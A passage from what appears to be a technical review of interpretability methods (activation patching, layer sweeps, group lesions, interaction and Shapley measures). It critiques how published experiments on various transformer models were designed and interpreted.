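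Meng and colleagues also tested whether the restored state at the subject's last token already held "Seattle", or held only the identity of the Space Needle and needed later MLPs to retrieve it. They restored the clean state again, but froze the MLP writes at that token at their corrupted values, which should matter little if the state already held the fact. With the MLPs frozen, restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring higher layers still had most of its effect. Freezing attention instead produced no such change with depth. The low layers' effect in the ordinary state curve therefore depended on a lookup in higher layers, which the comparison places in the middle MLPs.

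### Why the last layer always succeeds

Meng and colleagues were right not to make much of the late site. After the last layer $L$, only the normalisation and the output matrix remain, and the prediction depends on the state at the last position $T$ alone. A state patch there replaces $h^{R}_{L,T}$ with $h^{D}_{L,T}$, so

$$\text{logits}_{\text{patched}} = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\big(h^{D}_{L,T}\big) = \text{logits}_{D}$$

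The patched score equals the clean one, so recovery is exactly 1. This holds whatever layer $L$ does, even if it writes nothing. A state patch after layer $L$ at any earlier position has a recovery of exactly 0, because no later computation uses that position. A write patch on layer $L$ avoids this problem. It keeps the recipient's state $h^{R}_{L-1,T}$ and adds only the donor's last write, so its recovery can take any value.

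Jiang used the identity to check the patching software. The model was Mamba-130M, which has 24 blocks numbered from 0 and was fine-tuned on the odd-or-even and bracket tasks. Patching the state after block 23 at the answer position gave a recovery of 1.000 on both tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.000 across four training seeds. Jiang calls this result trivial and treats block 22 as the informative one. Recovery there was 0.975 on the odd-or-even task and 0.984 on the bracket task, although block 23 still had access to corrupted activity from every other position. The state at the answer position therefore nearly determines the answer by block 22. Most mechanisms would give similar recovery this close to the output, so the result isn't evidence that the model computes anything in particular at block 22.

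Bahador (2025), in *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning*, drew a stronger conclusion, taking a recovery of 100% at the output as evidence that knowledge of definitions is localised in the output layer. Bahador fine-tuned GPT-2 on 9,958 medical abstracts about epilepsy and asked it, "What is IEDs?" The clean text continued with the correct expansion, "interictal epileptiform discharges", and the corrupted text with a wrong one, "intracranial electrode diagnostics". The logit difference was 2.1928 in the clean run, 0.9691 in the corrupted run and 2.1928 after the patch.

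The paper's table describes the patch as replacing corrupted output weights with clean ones. But the two runs use the same model and differ only in their text, so their weights are identical, and swapping them would have left the score at 0.9691. A match to four decimal places suggests that the patch replaced the output layer's activations, which are the logits. If so, the experiment copied the clean logits into the corrupted run and then read them back. Patching the input to the output matrix would have given the same figure, by the identity above. Neither result would be evidence about where the model stores a definition.

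The contrast with "distributed" associative knowledge also fails, because Bahador patched different layers for different questions. For a question about what the discharges are associated with, Bahador patched a feed-forward layer and reported 56% recovery, but the published scores (0.76 clean, −0.34 corrupted, 0.43 patched) give 70% by the usual formula. For the same question, Bahador also patched what the paper calls a convolutional layer and reported 13.6% recovery. That figure is the share of the gap that remained, so the recovery was 86.4%. Patching the output layer for these questions would also have given 100% recovery.

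Another problem is that each prompt already contained a full answer, and the metric compared the logits of the answers' tokens at the position right after that answer. In the corrupted run for the definition, the score favoured the correct answer even before the patch. An experiment on recall would have to measure the prediction before the model has read any answer.

### Flat profiles

A sweep sometimes gives nearly the same value at every layer. Depending on the patch, this can reflect a property of the model or result from the design of the experiment.

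Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, studied an 18-layer transformer that predicts a missing value in a table from labelled examples. On data following the rule $y = ab + c$, they replaced the whole residual stream with its clean value after one layer at a time. Recovery was about 100% at every layer, which they describe as consistent with a highly distributed representation. However, patching the whole state at every position must give 100% recovery in any model, however its computation is organised, so this result confirms only that the patching code works.

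The results of sweeping individual attention heads were not fixed in advance, and they varied with depth. On the same data, restoring one head had its largest effect at layer 6, while lesioning that head did the most damage at layer 0, about five times as much as any other combination of head and layer. Running only the restoring sweep would have led a researcher to pick the wrong layer as the one the model can least do without.

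*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) reports the opposite profile. Marín forced each model to continue questions with either the right or the wrong answer, then patched the state entering each layer from the right run into the wrong run. One question says that a car wash is 100 metres away and asks whether to drive or walk there. Recovery averaged −0.01 in the middle layers and −0.05 in the late layers of LLaMA-2 13B, and 0.21 and 0.16 in those of Mistral 7B. In a third model, StableLM-2 1.6B, it was about 1 at every layer, including the first, and 1.38 on one category of questions. Marín judged that patch invalid and attributed the result to a mismatch in how the software stores that model's layers. From the other two models, Marín concluded that no single layer accounts for the difference between right and wrong answers.

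This conclusion is unsafe if the design is as Marín describes it. The two runs share the question and differ only in the final token. Because no position can attend to later ones, the states at all earlier positions are identical in both runs. Patching the final position's state as it enters the first layer therefore replaces the wrong token with the right one, and patching it at any later layer also reproduces the run with the right token. A correct full-state patch at that position should give a recovery of exactly 1 at every layer and for every question. Marín treats recovery from the first layer as a sign of error, but it is the expected result of this design.

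None of the three models gave that result. Even in StableLM, the standard deviation across questions was 0.74 to 0.89. In LLaMA and Mistral it was close to 1, so individual patches often moved the score by about the size of the whole gap, in either direction. Patching an irrelevant site would not do that. The sample answers in Marín's appendix are full sentences. If the runs used those, the identity would no longer hold, but the positions might not have matched either. Until someone repeats the sweep with a patch that passes the check, the near-zero averages provide little evidence about these models.

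Small values everywhere in a valid write-patch sweep could have several explanations. If forty layers contributed equally and additively, each would recover about 0.025, which noise could easily hide. The answer may need two inputs together, or the important site may be at a position the sweep didn't cover. Marín likewise leaves open whether the mechanism is distributed or local but undetected.

Position probably explains a null result in *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026). They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five worked examples of a task, such as turning "cat" into "CAT", followed by a new word. A simple classifier given the model's state at the last token of the examples identified which of eight tasks they showed, with 100% accuracy at each of the three layers reported. But when they replaced that state with its average over ten prompts for a different task, the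 model switched to that task in 0% of cases at all 28 layers. Replacing the state at the first token of the new word gave the same result.

The classifier's score is less impressive than it looks because the last token of the examples is itself an answer, and a word in capitals or a digit already reveals much about the task. Setting the state at that token to zero in layer 14 left the model's accuracy at 100%, so the model didn't need that copy of the information. It could still infer the task from the four other examples.

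Replacing activity at many token positions at once did change the model's output. With donor activity at every token of all five examples in layer 8, a model prompted to repeat a word wrote it in capitals instead in 96% of 50 trials. Replacing only the examples' answers gave 94%, while replacing only their inputs, or only the final example, gave 0%. This pattern fits redundancy across token positions. It doesn't show that the capability is spread across layers, since patching a single layer was enough when the patch covered the right tokens.

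The same patches had almost no effect by layer 16. Cheng and Zhang infer that the model's task is fixed by then, which agrees with how state curves at earlier positions fall after later positions have attended to them. They put the best depth at about 30% of the way through the layers. But their methods section lists only layers 8, 12, 14 and 16 for this model, so the best layer, 8, was also the lowest they tried.

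Cheng and Zhang also found that noise at the first token of the new word reduced accuracy by 53% to 100% in layers 0 to 14, and concluded that this position is necessary. The position is necessary, but the drop in accuracy doesn't show that it carries the identity of the task, because a model can't put a word into capitals without access to that word. Their single-position sweeps also left out the position where the answer appears. If the donor prompt had the same final word, patching the state there would have to succeed by the last layer.

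### Choosing a layer after seeing the results

The highest score in a layer sweep is usually an overestimate, because it is the largest of many noisy estimates. Suppose that none of 40 layers has any effect and that each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.05. The largest estimate will average about 2.2 standard errors above zero, an apparent recovery of 0.11. The usual 95% interval around 0.11 runs from about 0.01 to 0.21, which excludes zero. Errors in neighbouring layers tend to be correlated, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

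The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied questions that DeepSeek-14B answered correctly until the prompt claimed that an expert favoured a wrong option. To find where this claim took effect, they patched activity from the original prompt into the misleading one and measured how much of the preference for the correct answer returned. They compared these cases with matched controls in which the claim hadn't changed the answer.

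Of seven tests, only the initial scan over sites found more recovery in the changed cases than in the controls. When Li and colleagues patched the sites that the scan had selected, the difference was negative, and it was negative again on held-out questions. The negative values aren't good evidence that the sites do nothing. Every recovery score was limited to between 0 and 1, and the gap in the denominator differed in size between the groups, so the two averages aren't fully comparable. But the other tests clearly didn't reproduce the scan's positive result.

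When several layers tie for the highest probe score, the choice between them can create a false difference between models. On the bracket task, Jiang's probes reached a perfect score at two to four consecutive layers. In a four-layer Mamba model, the highest-scoring layer was layer 2 for some training seeds and layer 3 for others. Deleting the probe's direction removed 12% to 14% of the accuracy above chance at layer 2 and none at layer 3. Averaging over seeds would make this difference look like variation between trained models, though much of it comes from how the software breaks ties. Jiang takes the lowest layer that scores within half a percentage point of the best.

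The best layer also depends on what the researcher measures. In Jiang's sweep of Pythia-160M on the bracket task, probe accuracy was highest at layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7. For Mamba-130M, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, where deleting its direction lowered performance by 0.67 percentage points, compared with 46.3 points at layer 19.

Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, applied several of these precautions to Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers. Each prompt contained a table pairing four languages with symbols, followed by a passage and a request for the symbol of the passage's language. If the passage is in Japanese and the table pairs Japanese with K and Swedish with V, the answer is K. Mazaheri replaced the states at the last few tokens with those from another prompt, such as one with a Swedish passage and a different table.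 If the patch transfers the language and the model then uses the table in the original prompt, it should answer V. The score was the rate of this predicted answer minus the average rate of the other wrong symbols, so a patch that only made the model guess at random would score zero on average.

The score was indistinguishable from zero up to layer 33. It reached 0.113 at layer 36, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.177, and lay between 0.227 and 0.400 over layers 39 to 45. Mazaheri repeated the sweep with three donor pairings, each a different random assignment of donor prompts to recipients. The ranking of layers 39, 42 and 45 changed between pairings, so Mazaheri does not name a peak layer. With a single pairing, one layer would have looked like the clear peak, with no sign that this depended on the random assignment.

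The patch left the passage itself unchanged, so later layers could read it again and restore the original language. Mazaheri tested this by measuring how much of the donor's language remained at a fixed later depth. None remained after a patch at layer 33, about half remained after a patch at layer 36, and the amount levelled off from layer 39. The zero scores at lower layers therefore show only that an early patch doesn't last, and the model may still have information about the language there. Mazaheri favors rereading as the explanation, but the experiments don't rule out others, such as later layers overwriting the value for unrelated reasons.

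As patches approach the last layer, they necessarily replace more of the recipient's computation. The score stayed significant up to layer 57, but by layer 48 the rate of correct answers had fallen from 0.920 to 0.19. In gemma-4-31B, which has 62 layers, the score jumped to between 0.55 and 0.65 at layers where accuracy had fallen to between 0.09 and 0.15. Mazaheri interprets that jump as copying and treats layers as interpretable only if accuracy stays above about half, which leaves layers 36 to 42 for Qwen. This criterion is strict because it would also exclude a patch that produced the predicted answer every time, since accuracy would then be zero. Counting the donor's own answer separately, as He and Wu did with their three possible locations, would distinguish transfer from copying more directly.

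Donor pairing mattered even more for small components. In a second task, tracking objects as they changed places, Mazaheri tested 42 components, including whole states, attention and MLP writes, and single heads. Four pairings gave 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant effects after a correction for multiple tests, and only 14 components were significant in all four. Twelve others were significant in some pairings but not all, and ten of these were single heads at layer 39 with very small effects. Results for whole states and whole attention blocks were stable. An effect found for one head with one pairing is therefore weak evidence until it is repeated with other pairings.

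The baseline can also correct for selection. Mazaheri trained probes to identify the language among 20 candidates, choosing the layer on an inner split of the training data. Guessing would give 5% accuracy, but repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels, including the choice of layer, gave 9.0%. Mazaheri used this higher figure as the baseline for the real probes. Confidence intervals can also account for selection if the best layer is chosen again in every resample. Each resample can draw whole passages, since prompts built on the same passage aren't independent. If the choice keeps moving between layers 39 and 45, the data support a range of layers rather than a single one.

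## Lesioning and patching groups of layers, up to all of them

A sweep over single layers can give small values everywhere because many layers each contribute a little, or because several hold redundant copies. Lesioning several layers in the same run can distinguish these cases, since damage grows with each layer removed if every layer contributes a little, but appears only when the last copy is removed if the layers are redundant. The experimenter has to pick the right groups, because some groupings give the same result whatever the model does.

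### Which layers to lesion together

| Design | Layers lesioned in a 40-layer model | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 1–4, then 2–5, up to 37–40 | Whether neighbouring layers matter together |
| Cumulative, from the bottom | 1, then 1–2, up to 1–40 | Whether damage builds up before the last layers go |
| Cumulative, from the top | 40, then 39–40, up to 1–40 | How much is lost with the last layers alone |
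| Last layers only | 37–40 | Whether the behaviour needs them |
| All but the last | 1–36 | Whether the last layers can manage without the rest |
| One layer kept alone | Every layer except one | Whether that layer is enough by itself |
| All layers | 1–40 | Whether the lesion removes the behaviour at all |

Neighbouring windows share most of their layers, so one influential layer raises the curve at every window that includes it. A window can also be too narrow. If layers 5 and 30 hold copies of the same information, no four-layer window contains both.

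Lesions to many layers need replacement writes that disturb the state as little as possible. Setting 36 layers' writes to zero leaves little more than the embedding of the last token, and few capabilities would survive that. Writes from a corrupted run keep the state closer to normal, but they make the result trivial when every layer is patched. If both prompts end in the same token and every layer's write at the last position is replaced with the corrupted run's, the state there is the same as in the corrupted run. The embedding and all the writes added to it match, so the model must give the corrupted run's answer. This checks the software but doesn't show how the model organises the capability.

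### Joint effect and interaction

Let $F(S)$ be the score when the layers in a set $S$ are lesioned, and $F(\varnothing)$ the score of the intact model. The *joint effect* is the loss from lesioning the whole set in one run, and the *interaction* is the part of this loss that the single-layer losses don't account for:

$$D(S)=F(\varnothing)-F(S),\qquad I(S)=D(S)-\sum_{i\in S}D(\{i\})$$

An interaction of zero means that the loss from lesioning a group of layers equals the sum of the losses from lesioning each layer alone. The interaction is positive if the group's loss is larger than that sum, as happens when layers can compensate for each other, and negative if it is smaller, as happens when layers form a chain in which lesioning any one layer already causes the full loss.

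When a single number summarizes the interaction among more than two layers, opposite effects can cancel. Suppose $a_i$ is 1 when layer $i$ is intact and 0 when it is lesioned, and the score is $2\max(a_1,a_2)+2a_3a_4$. Layers 1 and 2 are copies, with an interaction of +2. Layers 3 and 4 form a chain, with an interaction of −2. The interaction over all four layers is therefore zero, the same as if each layer worked independently.

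### A four-layer example

The same switches can represent the four forms of organisation, each with an intact score of 4:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{final-only:}\quad & 4a_4 & \qquad \text{additive:}\quad & a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4\\
\text{redundant:}\quad & 4\max(a_1,a_2,a_3,a_4) & \qquad \text{serial:}\quad & 4\,a_1a_2a_3a_4
\end{aligned}
$$

| Layers lesioned | Loss, final-only | Loss, additive | Loss, redundant | Loss, serial |
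|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Layer 4 (last layer only) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Layers 1–3 (all but the last) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Layers 2–4 (layer 1 kept alone) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Layers 1–4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| *Sum of the four single-layer losses* | 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| *Interaction over all four layers* | 0 | 0 | +4 | −12 |

Two of these lesions, one of the last layer and one of the first three layers, are enough to tell the four models apart. The losses from them, in that order, are (4, 0) for the final-only model, (1, 3) for the additive model, (0, 0) for the redundant model and (4, 4) for the serial model. Neither lesion is enough alone, because lesioning the last layer gives a loss of 4 in both the final-only and serial models, and lesioning the first three gives no loss in either the final-only or the redundant model.

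The all-layer lesion reduces performance by 4 in every model, so it can't distinguish between them. It is still worth running because the interaction is calculated from it, and because a null result from lesioning fewer layers means little if lesioning all of them can't remove the behaviour. The interaction is also incomplete evidence, because it is zero for both the final-only and the additive model, which differ in whether the capability is confined to the final readout or spread across layers.

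Cumulative lesions can also fail to distinguish between models. Lesioning from the top down removes all capability from both the final-only and serial models at the first step. Lesioning from the bottom up removes none from the final-only and redundant models until the fourth step. A researcher who plots only one of the two curves can therefore mistake one organisation for another.

It is tempting to reduce all these results to one figure per layer. Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to do this in 1953, for sharing out the proceeds of a cooperative game. Applied to layers, the Shapley value is the average loss that a layer's removal adds, taken over every order in which the $n$ layers could be removed:

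$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[D(S\cup\{i\})-D(S)\big]$$

In the final-only model, layer 4 gets a Shapley value of 4 and the others get 0. In each of the other three models, every layer gets 1. Removing an additive layer always reduces capability by 1. Removing a redundant layer reduces it by 4 if the other three are already gone and by nothing otherwise, which averages to 1 because each layer is removed last in a quarter of the orders. Removing a serial layer reduces it by 4 only if that layer is removed first, which also happens in a quarter of the orders. Shapley values show how much of the total loss to assign to each layer, but they can't show whether removing that layer alone would eliminate a quarter of the capability, all of it or none. Calculating them exactly also requires testing every possible set of layers. A 16-layer model has 65,536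 sets and a 40-layer model has over a trillion, so in practice researchers would have to sample orders at random.

The switches in the final-only model are unrealistic in one respect, because a real final-layer mechanism needs input from the layers below. In the model trained to answer in capitals, the top layers can turn "Rome" into "ROME" only if the lower layers supply "Rome". Lesioning the lower layers would remove the capitals along with the answer, giving (4, 4), the serial pattern, even though the training changed nothing below the top two layers. A result of (4, 0) is therefore good evidence for a late mechanism, but (4, 4) is weak evidence against one. Ruling out this explanation of a (4, 4) result requires an intervention that separates the readout from its inputs.

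### Restoring groups of writes

Some interactions change sign when the experiment patches layers to restore the behaviour instead of lesioning them. If $R(S)$ is the recovery from restoring the clean writes of every layer in $S$, the interaction is $R(S)-\sum_{i\in S} R(\{i\})$. With two redundant copies, restoring either one gives a recovery of 1, and so does restoring both, so the interaction is −1. A chain also gives −1, because the later layer's clean write already contains the earlier layer's result. The interaction is +1 when the answer needs two separate inputs and restoring only one recovers nothing. A positive interaction therefore suggests backup in a lesion experiment but joint dependence in a restoration experiment.

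Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, ran an unusually complete restoration experiment. Each prompt contained eight worked examples followed by a new item, such as a description of an animal that barks and fetches sticks. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", the 16-layer model Pythia-1B never gave "dog" a higher probability than "cat". With balanced labels, it did so 56% of the time. Liu then ran a control with the same final question but correctly labelled examples, and copied attention writes from that run into the failed one.

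Restoring layer 7 alone recovered 47.8% of the gap in the probability of "dog". Layer 11 recovered 42.4%, layer 10 recovered 25.9%, and each of the other 13 layers recovered less than 11%. Together, layers 7, 10 and 11 recovered 98.4%. To test whether any three layers would do as well, Liu patched all 560 possible trios. The average recovery was 18.0%, and only 1.4% of trios exceeded 80%. Layers 7, 10 and 11 ranked second, with 113.5% on the prompts used for this search. Layer 7 was in all of the top ten trios, although only 105 of the 560 contain it. The search is a strong control for the number of layers patched. The single-layer results count against a mechanism confined to the end of the stack, since none of the last four layers recovered much by itself.

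The chosen trio also recovered between 95.3% and 104.1% on three separate groups of prompts not used in the search. However, these prompts contained the same eight examples in different orders, so the test doesn't show that the trio would work with other examples.

How independent the layers look depends on whether recovery is measured in probability or in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). In probability, they look almost independent, because the three single-layer figures add up to 116.1%, not far above the joint 98.4%. The patch raised the average probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, against 0.443 in the control. Near the bottom of this range, a large change in log-odds hardly changes the probability. If two layers each closed half the gap in log-odds, each would recover only 30% of the gap in probability, but together they would recover all of it, which would appear as an interaction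 of +40 percentage points even though their effects are perfectly additive in log-odds.

Converting Liu's averages gives shifts in log-odds of about 1.8 for layer 7, 1.7 for layer 11 and 1.3 for layer 10. These add up to 4.8, but the joint shift is only 2.7. The conversion is rough because it uses averages over prompts, but on this scale the three layers' effects overlap heavily, as they would if the layers were copies of one another or steps in a chain. Liu found little sign of a chain between the two heads in layers 10 and 11 that pushed hardest for "cat", since only 1.6% of the effect passed from one to the other.

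The same problem affects a claim about single attention heads. The best head recovered 16.7%, the best four together 87.6% and the best eight 129.8%. Liu calls the eight super-additive because they overshoot the control, but eight heads that each recovered up to 16.7% could reach 133.6% by simple addition. Four could reach only 66.8%, so their 87.6% does exceed the sum, though additive changes in log-odds could produce an excess that large.

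The results were quite different for Llama-3.2-1B, a second 16-layer model. Patching the best single layer recovered only 6.7%, but patching the best five together recovered 89.2%, at least 55 points more than the sum of their individual recoveries. A single-layer sweep alone would have suggested that attention hardly mattered. Patching all 16 layers recovered 100%, but this result is uninformative because both prompts end in the same token, so the patch had to reproduce the control answer.

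Lesioning the two heads that promoted "cat" did not bring "dog" back, and it lowered accuracy on the control prompts. Liu concludes that the heads are sufficient but not necessary, and that the mechanism is distributed. But the lesion and patch results might differ for a simpler reason. Setting a head to zero only removes its support for "cat", while the patch also supplies evidence for "dog". The lesion also covered only two of 128 heads. To match the successful patch, it would have to cover all of layers 7, 10 and 11.

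### Blocking one route through every layer

An all-layer lesion is more informative if it removes only one kind of information. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) applies such a lesion to Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses between options instead of generating text. Each option has a name and a description, and the model reads the option's score from a marker token placed in front of it. Tokens in Laya can attend in both directions, unlike those in most language models.

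To see which part of the option the model relied on, they moved each name onto another option's description. A version they fine-tuned followed the misplaced name in 66.9% of 320 test questions. They then blocked attention from each marker to the tokens of its own option's name, in chosen layers numbered 0 to 27.

| Layers in which markers can't attend to names | Questions where the model follows the name | Accuracy with names in their normal places |
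|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 90.3% |
| 14–17 | 16.2% | 90.0% |
| 16–19 | 15.0% | 90.0% |
| All 28 | 3.8% | 90.6% |

Accuracy with the normal names barely changed, even when the block covered every layer, because the descriptions supplied the same answer. The lesion therefore removed the model's reliance on names but left it able to answer correctly. Blocking other routes, such as attention from the markers to the question or to the other options, changed the rate by at most 5.9 points in any four-layer window.

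Blocking layer 16 had the largest single-layer effect, 41.2 points, compared with 50.7 points for blocking layers 14 to 17 together. Khan and colleagues infer that the model reads the name "redundantly" across several layers, but this doesn't follow from their numbers. Layer 17 accounts for at least another 5 points, so if blocking layers 14 and 15 separately has no effect, the interaction is at most 4.5 points. The results fit one dominant layer and some smaller contributions that roughly add up. A window would have a larger effect than its best layer even if the layers' effects simply added, so only an effect larger than their sum would indicate that the layers back each other up.

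The state-patching results are consistent with this. Khan and colleagues copied states from a run with the normal names into the run with misplaced ones, and measured how much of the preference for the correct description returned. The table gives the values for the two sets of questions they used to select components.

| Clean states copied after layer | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
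| At the markers | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| At the name tokens | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Repairing the names works only until attention has carried their information to the markers, after which repairing the markers works instead. The curves cross at layer 16, where the single-layer block had its largest effect, and the smaller step at layer 13 also matches a layer where blocking mattered. On the other two sets of questions, recovery at the markers was still only 0.14 after layer 15 and then jumped to 0.70. The agreement between blocking and patching is valuable because they have different weaknesses. Patching states can't show which layer moved the information. Blocking can, but it creates attention patterns that never occurred in training, whereas patching uses states from a normal run.

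Khan and colleagues also lesioned whole attention layers, one at a time, by replacing the output of all 16 heads in a layer with its average. The rate of following the name fell by at least 5 points for layers 0, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 15, but not for layer 16, so whole-layer lesions alone would have made the most important layer look irrelevant. This is probably because layer 16 attends to descriptions as well as names. Blocking attention to the descriptions in that layer made the model follow names more often, so lesioning the whole layer removes two opposing influences.

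Lesions of growing sets of heads show why a group lesion needs a control of the same size. On the two sets of questions that Khan and colleagues hadn't used for selection, the rate started at 75.0%. Removing the 80 most influential heads lowered it to 29.4%, but also cut accuracy with normal names from 90.3% to 41.9%. Removing 80 random heads left that accuracy at 85.2%. The chosen heads therefore matter more than most, but removing 80 of them damages far more than the model's reading of names.

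Another fine-tuned version of Laya, trained on examples with randomised names, followed the misplaced name only 11.2% of the time. When Khan and colleagues blocked attention to the names in layers 14 to 17, this rate fell slightly, to 4.7%, but blocking attention to the descriptions in the same layers raised it to 55.9%. Training had therefore not removed the route. The model still read the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed them.

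To find which layers accounted for the effect of this training, the researchers copied blocks of layers from the name-randomised version into the ordinary one. This is a form of *model stitching*, in which some layers of a network come from one model and the rest from another. Copying everything lowered the rate of following names from 75.0% to 14.4%. Copying only the lower 14 layers produced 66% of this reduction, and copying only the upper 14 produced 65%. Copying only the final scoring stage produced none of it, so a correction there can't explain the change.

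The two halves' shares sum to 131%, which suggests that they overlap. In a second pair of models, trained the same way on fewer kinds of question, the lower half's share was 21% and the upper half's was 45%, a total of only 66%. So the interaction changed sign between two pairs with the same architecture and nearly the same training. Khan and colleagues warn that because the two halves had trained together, the shares describe the layers they copied and not where the improvement is. Copied layers may also work badly with layers they weren't trained with, which could lower either share.

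### Pairs of states that work better together

In Laya, the effects of neighbouring layers roughly add up. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) report the opposite for instructions in *Patches of Nonlinearity*. They gave OLMo-2 models an instruction, such as to state whether an animal can fly, followed by the animal. They saved the state at the instruction's last token, which they call an instruction vector. In a second run, they replaced the whole instruction with a filler token and copied the saved state onto the filler at one layer or at two. Their main score was the increase in the right answer's reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the model ranks the answer first, 1/2 if second, and so on.

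For the question about flying, the 1-billion-parameter base model gained 0.17 when Bigoulaeva and colleagues patched layers 4 and 8 together. The ten best results were all pairs, and the tenth gained 0.05, so patching either layer alone can have gained no more than about 0.05. The pair therefore gained at least about 0.07 more than the two layers' separate gains combined. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction vectors are *superadditive*, and they warn that testing components one at a time will undervalue any that work only alongside another. Their warning is sound, since a single-layer sweep would have found almost nothing here.

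The general claim has weaker support than the example. On antonym prompts, in a version of the model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, patching layer 0 alone gained 0.10 and layer 3 alone gained 0.11, but patching both gained only 0.07. Their statistical test is also inconclusive. It counted the prompts on which the pair's effect was greater than *or equal to* the sum of the separate effects, so a prompt would count in favour of the claim even if no patch did anything or the effects merely added up. They also ran the test on single layers, for which the comparison is meaningless.

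Even a true excess has several explanations. One is that reciprocal rank rises faster near the top of the ranking, much as probability rises faster away from zero. If two patches each halved the answer's rank, starting from 20th, either one alone would move it to 10th and raise its reciprocal rank by 0.05. Together they would move it to 5th, a gain of 0.15, which is more than the sum of the separate gains.

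The patches also overlap, because each replaces the whole state. When a researcher patches layers 4 and 8 at the same token, the second patch erases the first one's effect at that position, though later tokens can still read that effect in the layers between. The pair therefore supplies the instruction over a longer stretch of layers rather than combining the two layers' separate contributions. In the 1-billion-parameter models, adding the last layer, 15, to layer 3 or layer 0 left the gain on antonyms unchanged, which fits this account because no later layer remains to read the patched token. Write patches would better test whether layers 4 and 8 each contribute something the other lacks.

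### Removing workspace content from bands of layers

The motor-layer hypothesis predicts that most reasoning will survive a lesion that spares the token about to be produced. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a lesion of roughly this kind. At every position, in every layer of a chosen band, the researchers found the ten lens vectors most active in the state and deleted the state's projection onto each. They exempted any token among the ten most likely next tokens in the normal run, so that the lesion wouldn't just delete the answer. The light, medium and heavy versions of the lesion covered different ranges of layers.

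Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally scored close to 100% on questions that need an unstated intermediate step, such as the one about the spider's legs, but it scored nearly zero under the heavy lesion. The lesion changed next-token predictions on ordinary text much less. When a prediction did change, the model tended to stay fluent but give a generic continuation that ignored the wider context, such as the historical setting of a speech.

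Gurnee and colleagues then tested fourteen tasks. Even the heavy lesion had almost no effect on how well the model answered multiple-choice knowledge questions, picked the odd one out, extracted an answer from a passage, classified sentiment or judged whether a sentence was grammatical. The lesioned model performed well below an intact smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, at decoding ciphers, completing analogies, summarising, recalling trivia, multi-step reasoning, translating and writing sonnets.

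The spared tasks show that the heavy lesion didn't impair everything the model does. They are an imperfect control, though, because most of them let the model choose among a few options or copy from a passage, while most of the impaired tasks require it to produce its own text. General damage to the model's writing could therefore create the same split. The mathematics results are some evidence against this explanation, because Sonnet 4.5 withstood the lesion much better when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly, even though writing out the working takes far more text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written text then holds the intermediate results that the model would otherwise keep in its workspace.

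These results are evidence against a readout-only account of multi-step reasoning, but they don't show how much each layer contributes. A later layer can write the deleted content back, so a wider band may do more damage simply because it leaves fewer layers that can restore it. The random-direction control covered only the medium range, so it doesn't show how much harm a random lesion as broad as the heavy one would do. Comparing bands of equal width at different depths would help separate the effects of width and location. Location seems to matter. In a related experiment on how models describe their own experience, the researchers kept to the first third of the workspace, L38 to L54, because later ranges tended to make the answers incoherent.

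### The last window against all of them

Looped transformers are useful for comparing a late lesion with a complete one because they run the same layers several times, which makes the repeated steps explicit. Wang and Reid studied Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125. Ouro-2.6B runs all 48 of its layers four times. Huginn-0125 has two layers at the start, a core of four layers that ran sixteen times in their experiments, and two layers at the end. Wang and Reid ablated workspace content along lens directions, as Gurnee and colleagues did, and varied how much of the run the ablation covered.

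In Huginn, ablating only the last window worked exactly as well as ablating every window. In Ouro, the ablation had to cover every remaining loop because each loop tended to rebuild the original content.

Ouro's behaviour resembles that of the redundant toy model, in which a partial lesion has little effect. Huginn's result is harder to classify. The loss from lesioning the last layer equals the loss from lesioning all layers in both the final-only and the serial toy models, so this comparison alone can't show that the earlier recurrences are unnecessary. Wang and Reid also found workspace content throughout all sixteen recurrences. From other interventions, they concluded that Huginn keeps recomputing this content from the input, which it feeds back into the core each time. An early ablation may therefore do little because a later recurrence restores what was lost, and ablating the last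 window may matter most because no recurrence follows to restore it. In that case, the large effect of ablating the last window wouldn't mean that the content originates there.

Wang and Reid also report that one null result disappeared when they ablated ten directions instead of one. So even a lesion across every layer can be too narrow if it leaves other copies of the content within each layer.

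### Layers in one window can do different jobs

Lesioning a window of layers can do more damage than lesioning any one of them, whether the layers share one job or do different jobs that the behaviour needs. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 completes the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the lens readout, 21 reaches the top at about L71, 42 follows roughly eight layers later, and 49 gets there only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that each number affected the answer at the depth where it reached the top. A lesion from L70 to the end would disrupt all three steps and cause one large loss, which would not reveal that the layers had been doing an addition, a multiplication and another addition.

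The layers may even serve different tasks. In another of their experiments, the model needed lens vectors in earlier layers to avoid mentioning a concept, but to name the concept it needed lens vectors in later layers instead. Lesioning a band that includes both sets of layers would impair both abilities, and a researcher who tested only one ability would credit it to the whole band.

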